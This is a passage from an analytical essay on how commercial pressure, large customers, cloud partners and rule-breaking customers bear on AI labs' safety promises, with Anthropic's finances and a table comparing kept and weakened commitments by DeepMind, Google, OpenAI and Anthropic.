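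In September, Anthropic's Amodei published a long essay urging the industry to release new capabilities more slowly. That same month, the company launched Opus 5.5 to compete with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (Almazora, 2026, *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill*). Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic would let outside evaluators work inside the company whatever its competitors did, but would take the other steps only if the whole industry did. He also took the prospectus to mean that Anthropic would lose to its rivals unless it used AI to speed up its own AI research. If he is right, Anthropic can hardly promise to stop that research while its rivals continue theirs.

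### How large customers gain power

A customer that accounts for much of a lab's revenue could also press it to change its rules. When Anthropic's annualized revenue reached $4 billion in 2025, two coding tools, Cursor and GitHub Copilot, brought in about $1.2 billion of it, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic revenue tied to two customers as AI pricing war threatens margins*. GitHub's owner, Microsoft, was also OpenAI's largest investor.

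Anthropic's prospectus later showed that two unnamed customers each supplied 12% of its 2025 revenue, or about $550 million, as 程 (2026) reported in *Anthropic招股书，全招了*. Investors guessed that these were the same two companies.

Research on drug prices suggests that size alone gives a customer little bargaining power. In a 2010 study, Sara Fisher Ellison and Christopher Snyder compared what American buyers paid for antibiotics. Large drugstore chains got a modest discount on drugs that several manufacturers made, but none on drugs that only one manufacturer made. Hospitals paid much less than drugstores, apparently because they can restrict which drugs their doctors prescribe and so make manufacturers compete to be included.

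Cursor and GitHub Copilot are more like the hospitals because they offer models from several labs and can steer users from one to another. Cursor went further and built its own model on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese lab Moonshot AI, according to Sacra's *Anthropic*.

Studies of profits are more mixed. Panos Patatoukas found in 2012 that American suppliers whose sales were more concentrated among a few customers tended to be more profitable, partly because a few large accounts are cheaper to serve. Paul Irvine and colleagues found in 2016 that this holds only for mature relationships. Early on, these suppliers earned less, probably because they had spent heavily to win and serve buyers who could still leave. Anthropic's relationships with its largest customers were only a year or two old in 2025.

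Losing one of the two customers would have hurt Anthropic's growth more than its survival. At the end of 2025 it had about 30 months of runway at that year's operating loss. Assuming it saved nothing on computing, it would have had about 28 months without one of them and a little under 27 without both. The full boycott that Hegseth announced could have cost it several times as much as losing either customer.

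Anthropic has since become less dependent on any single buyer. No customer supplied more than 10% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, though the top five supplied about 25%, according to Sacra. Their share was 21% in the third quarter, which implies about 29% in the first half. Anthropic has also been offering businesses lower prices in exchange for non-cancelable multi-year contracts with minimum payments, Kahn reported. By the end of September, its customers had committed to $13.8 billion of future purchases, less than one quarter's revenue.

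A business customer has little reason to fight publicly over a red line. Most companies have no use for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, and one that dislikes a lab's rules can buy from another lab. Sacra reports that Spellbook, which sells contract-review software, moved much of its spending to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a competing legal product. Labs can also put pressure on customers. In June 2025 Anthropic cut off most of Windsurf's direct access to Claude at short notice, amid reports that OpenAI was about to buy the coding company.

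The cloud companies are harder to refuse than ordinary customers. Almazora pointed out that Amazon, Google and Microsoft each invest in Anthropic, buy from it, supply its computers, resell its models and compete with it. Anthropic warned investors that the three companies' incentives "may not be fully aligned" with its own. Any of them could ask Anthropic to change its rules while negotiating something else, and outsiders would probably never learn of it.

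### Revenue from customers who break the rules

Customers can also weaken a rule by ignoring it. According to Sacra, Anthropic estimated that customers who violated its usage policy or commercial terms supplied 5–7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. That comes to between $1.7 billion and $2.3 billion, far more than the Pentagon contract was worth. Many of these violations may be minor or unrelated to safety, but a lab could gain revenue on this scale by enforcing its rules loosely. It could do so without announcing anything or changing its published policy.

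Anthropic has sometimes turned down revenue. In September 2025 it stopped selling to companies more than 50% owned by businesses based in China or other countries where it doesn't offer Claude. Its terms already excluded customers inside China, but some Chinese companies had been buying through subsidiaries abroad. Anthropic said governments could force these companies to share data or help intelligence agencies, and that the companies could use Claude to develop competing models.

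An Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that the decision would cost the company revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Amodei later put the sum at several hundred million. The company had just raised $13 billion, and its annualized revenue had grown from about $1 billion to more than $5 billion in eight months (Anthropic, 2025). A loss of $300 million a year would be about 6% of that revenue, or roughly 18 days of growth at that pace.

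This is good evidence that Anthropic will sometimes give up more money for a rule than the Pentagon contract would have brought in. It is weaker evidence that Anthropic acted purely on principle, because the rule also kept Claude away from competitors and matched what many US officials wanted.

### Whether commercial pressure breaks more promises

| Promise | What happened | Main stated reason | Money at the time |
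|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind, 2014: no military or intelligence use | Google let the Pentagon use Gemini for classified work in 2026 | Google wanted to support national security | Alphabet earned more than $100 billion a year |
| Google, 2018: no weapons or abusive surveillance | Removed in 2025 | Global competition; democracies should lead | $100 billion yearly profit |
| OpenAI: no military use | Narrowed in 2024 | Clearer rules; useful security work | Losing money, with Microsoft's backing |
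| Anthropic, 2023: pause if safety work falls behind | Replaced in 2026 | A pause by one lab may not reduce risk | About $50 billion in cash |
| Anthropic: no mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons | Kept under an ultimatum | – | About $50 billion in cash |

The labs weakened four of these promises without facing a public ultimatum over them, and they kept the one promise that did face an ultimatum. But the comparison is unfair, because competition affects every promise every year and ultimatums are rare. Suppose commercial pressure has a 10% chance of breaking a promise in any year, while an ultimatum arrives in 4% of years and succeeds half the time. Commercial pressure would then break five times as many promises (10% a year against 2%), even though an ultimatum would be five times as likely to break a promise in a year when one came (50% against 10%).

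The two kinds of pressure also overlap. Google negotiated its 2026 deal after seeing the Pentagon punish Anthropic, so it had reason to fear the consequences of refusing as well as to want the business.

A lab can give in to competition more comfortably than to a threat, because it can choose when to change its policy, write the explanation itself and present the result as an improvement. An ultimatum has a deadline and an obvious adversary, so everyone can see who backed down. Giving in to a threat therefore has a higher *K*, the loss of staff, customers and trust.

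Defenders of the labs reply that some of these changes were sincere. A company should be able to correct a bad rule, and Anthropic had learned in two years that its danger thresholds were much harder to measure than it had expected. It revised the policy before reaching the levels it thought it couldn't handle alone, instead of keeping the promise on paper by defining the later requirements loosely. The new policy also requires a public report on the risks of its models every three to six months, which the old one did not.

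It is hard to tell whether a lab is sincere about why it changed a rule when the change is also profitable. A lab that revises its rules only because of new evidence should sometimes revise them in ways that cost it money. Anthropic did this when it changed its rules on Chinese-controlled companies, which makes its explanation of the other revision somewhat more believable. But a promise is still weaker than a red line if the lab will drop it whenever it sincerely thinks keeping it has become unwise.

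The promises also differed greatly in what they cost to keep. Suppose a lab with yearly revenue of $14 billion, Anthropic's rate in February 2026, is growing by 10% a month. If it pauses for six months and its revenue stays flat, it loses about $2.9 billion during the pause. If it then grows at the old rate, it still earns 44% less at every later date than it would have without the pause. A ban on two military uses might cost the same lab a contract worth $100 million a year. (The estimate for the pause is probably too high, because a lab can win customers with the models it already has.)

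A pause also loses much of its purpose if competitors continue, since its aim is to reduce the total risk. Anthropic did not apply that reasoning to its two military bans, although the Pentagon could get models from OpenAI and xAI. It objected to mass surveillance because taking part would be wrong, which remains true if someone else does it. This kind of reason makes a red line sturdier, because competitors can't weaken it by crossing it first.

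Narrow red lines are also easier to keep. OpenAI's original ban excluded every military customer and Google's excluded every weapon, so each covered some work that the company later decided was harmless or even desirable. Anthropic's two bans left it free to do nearly everything else the Pentagon wanted. But if autonomous weapons become a large part of military spending, a red line that cost Anthropic half a percent of its revenue in 2026 could cost it much more in 2030, when its computing bills will also be far larger.
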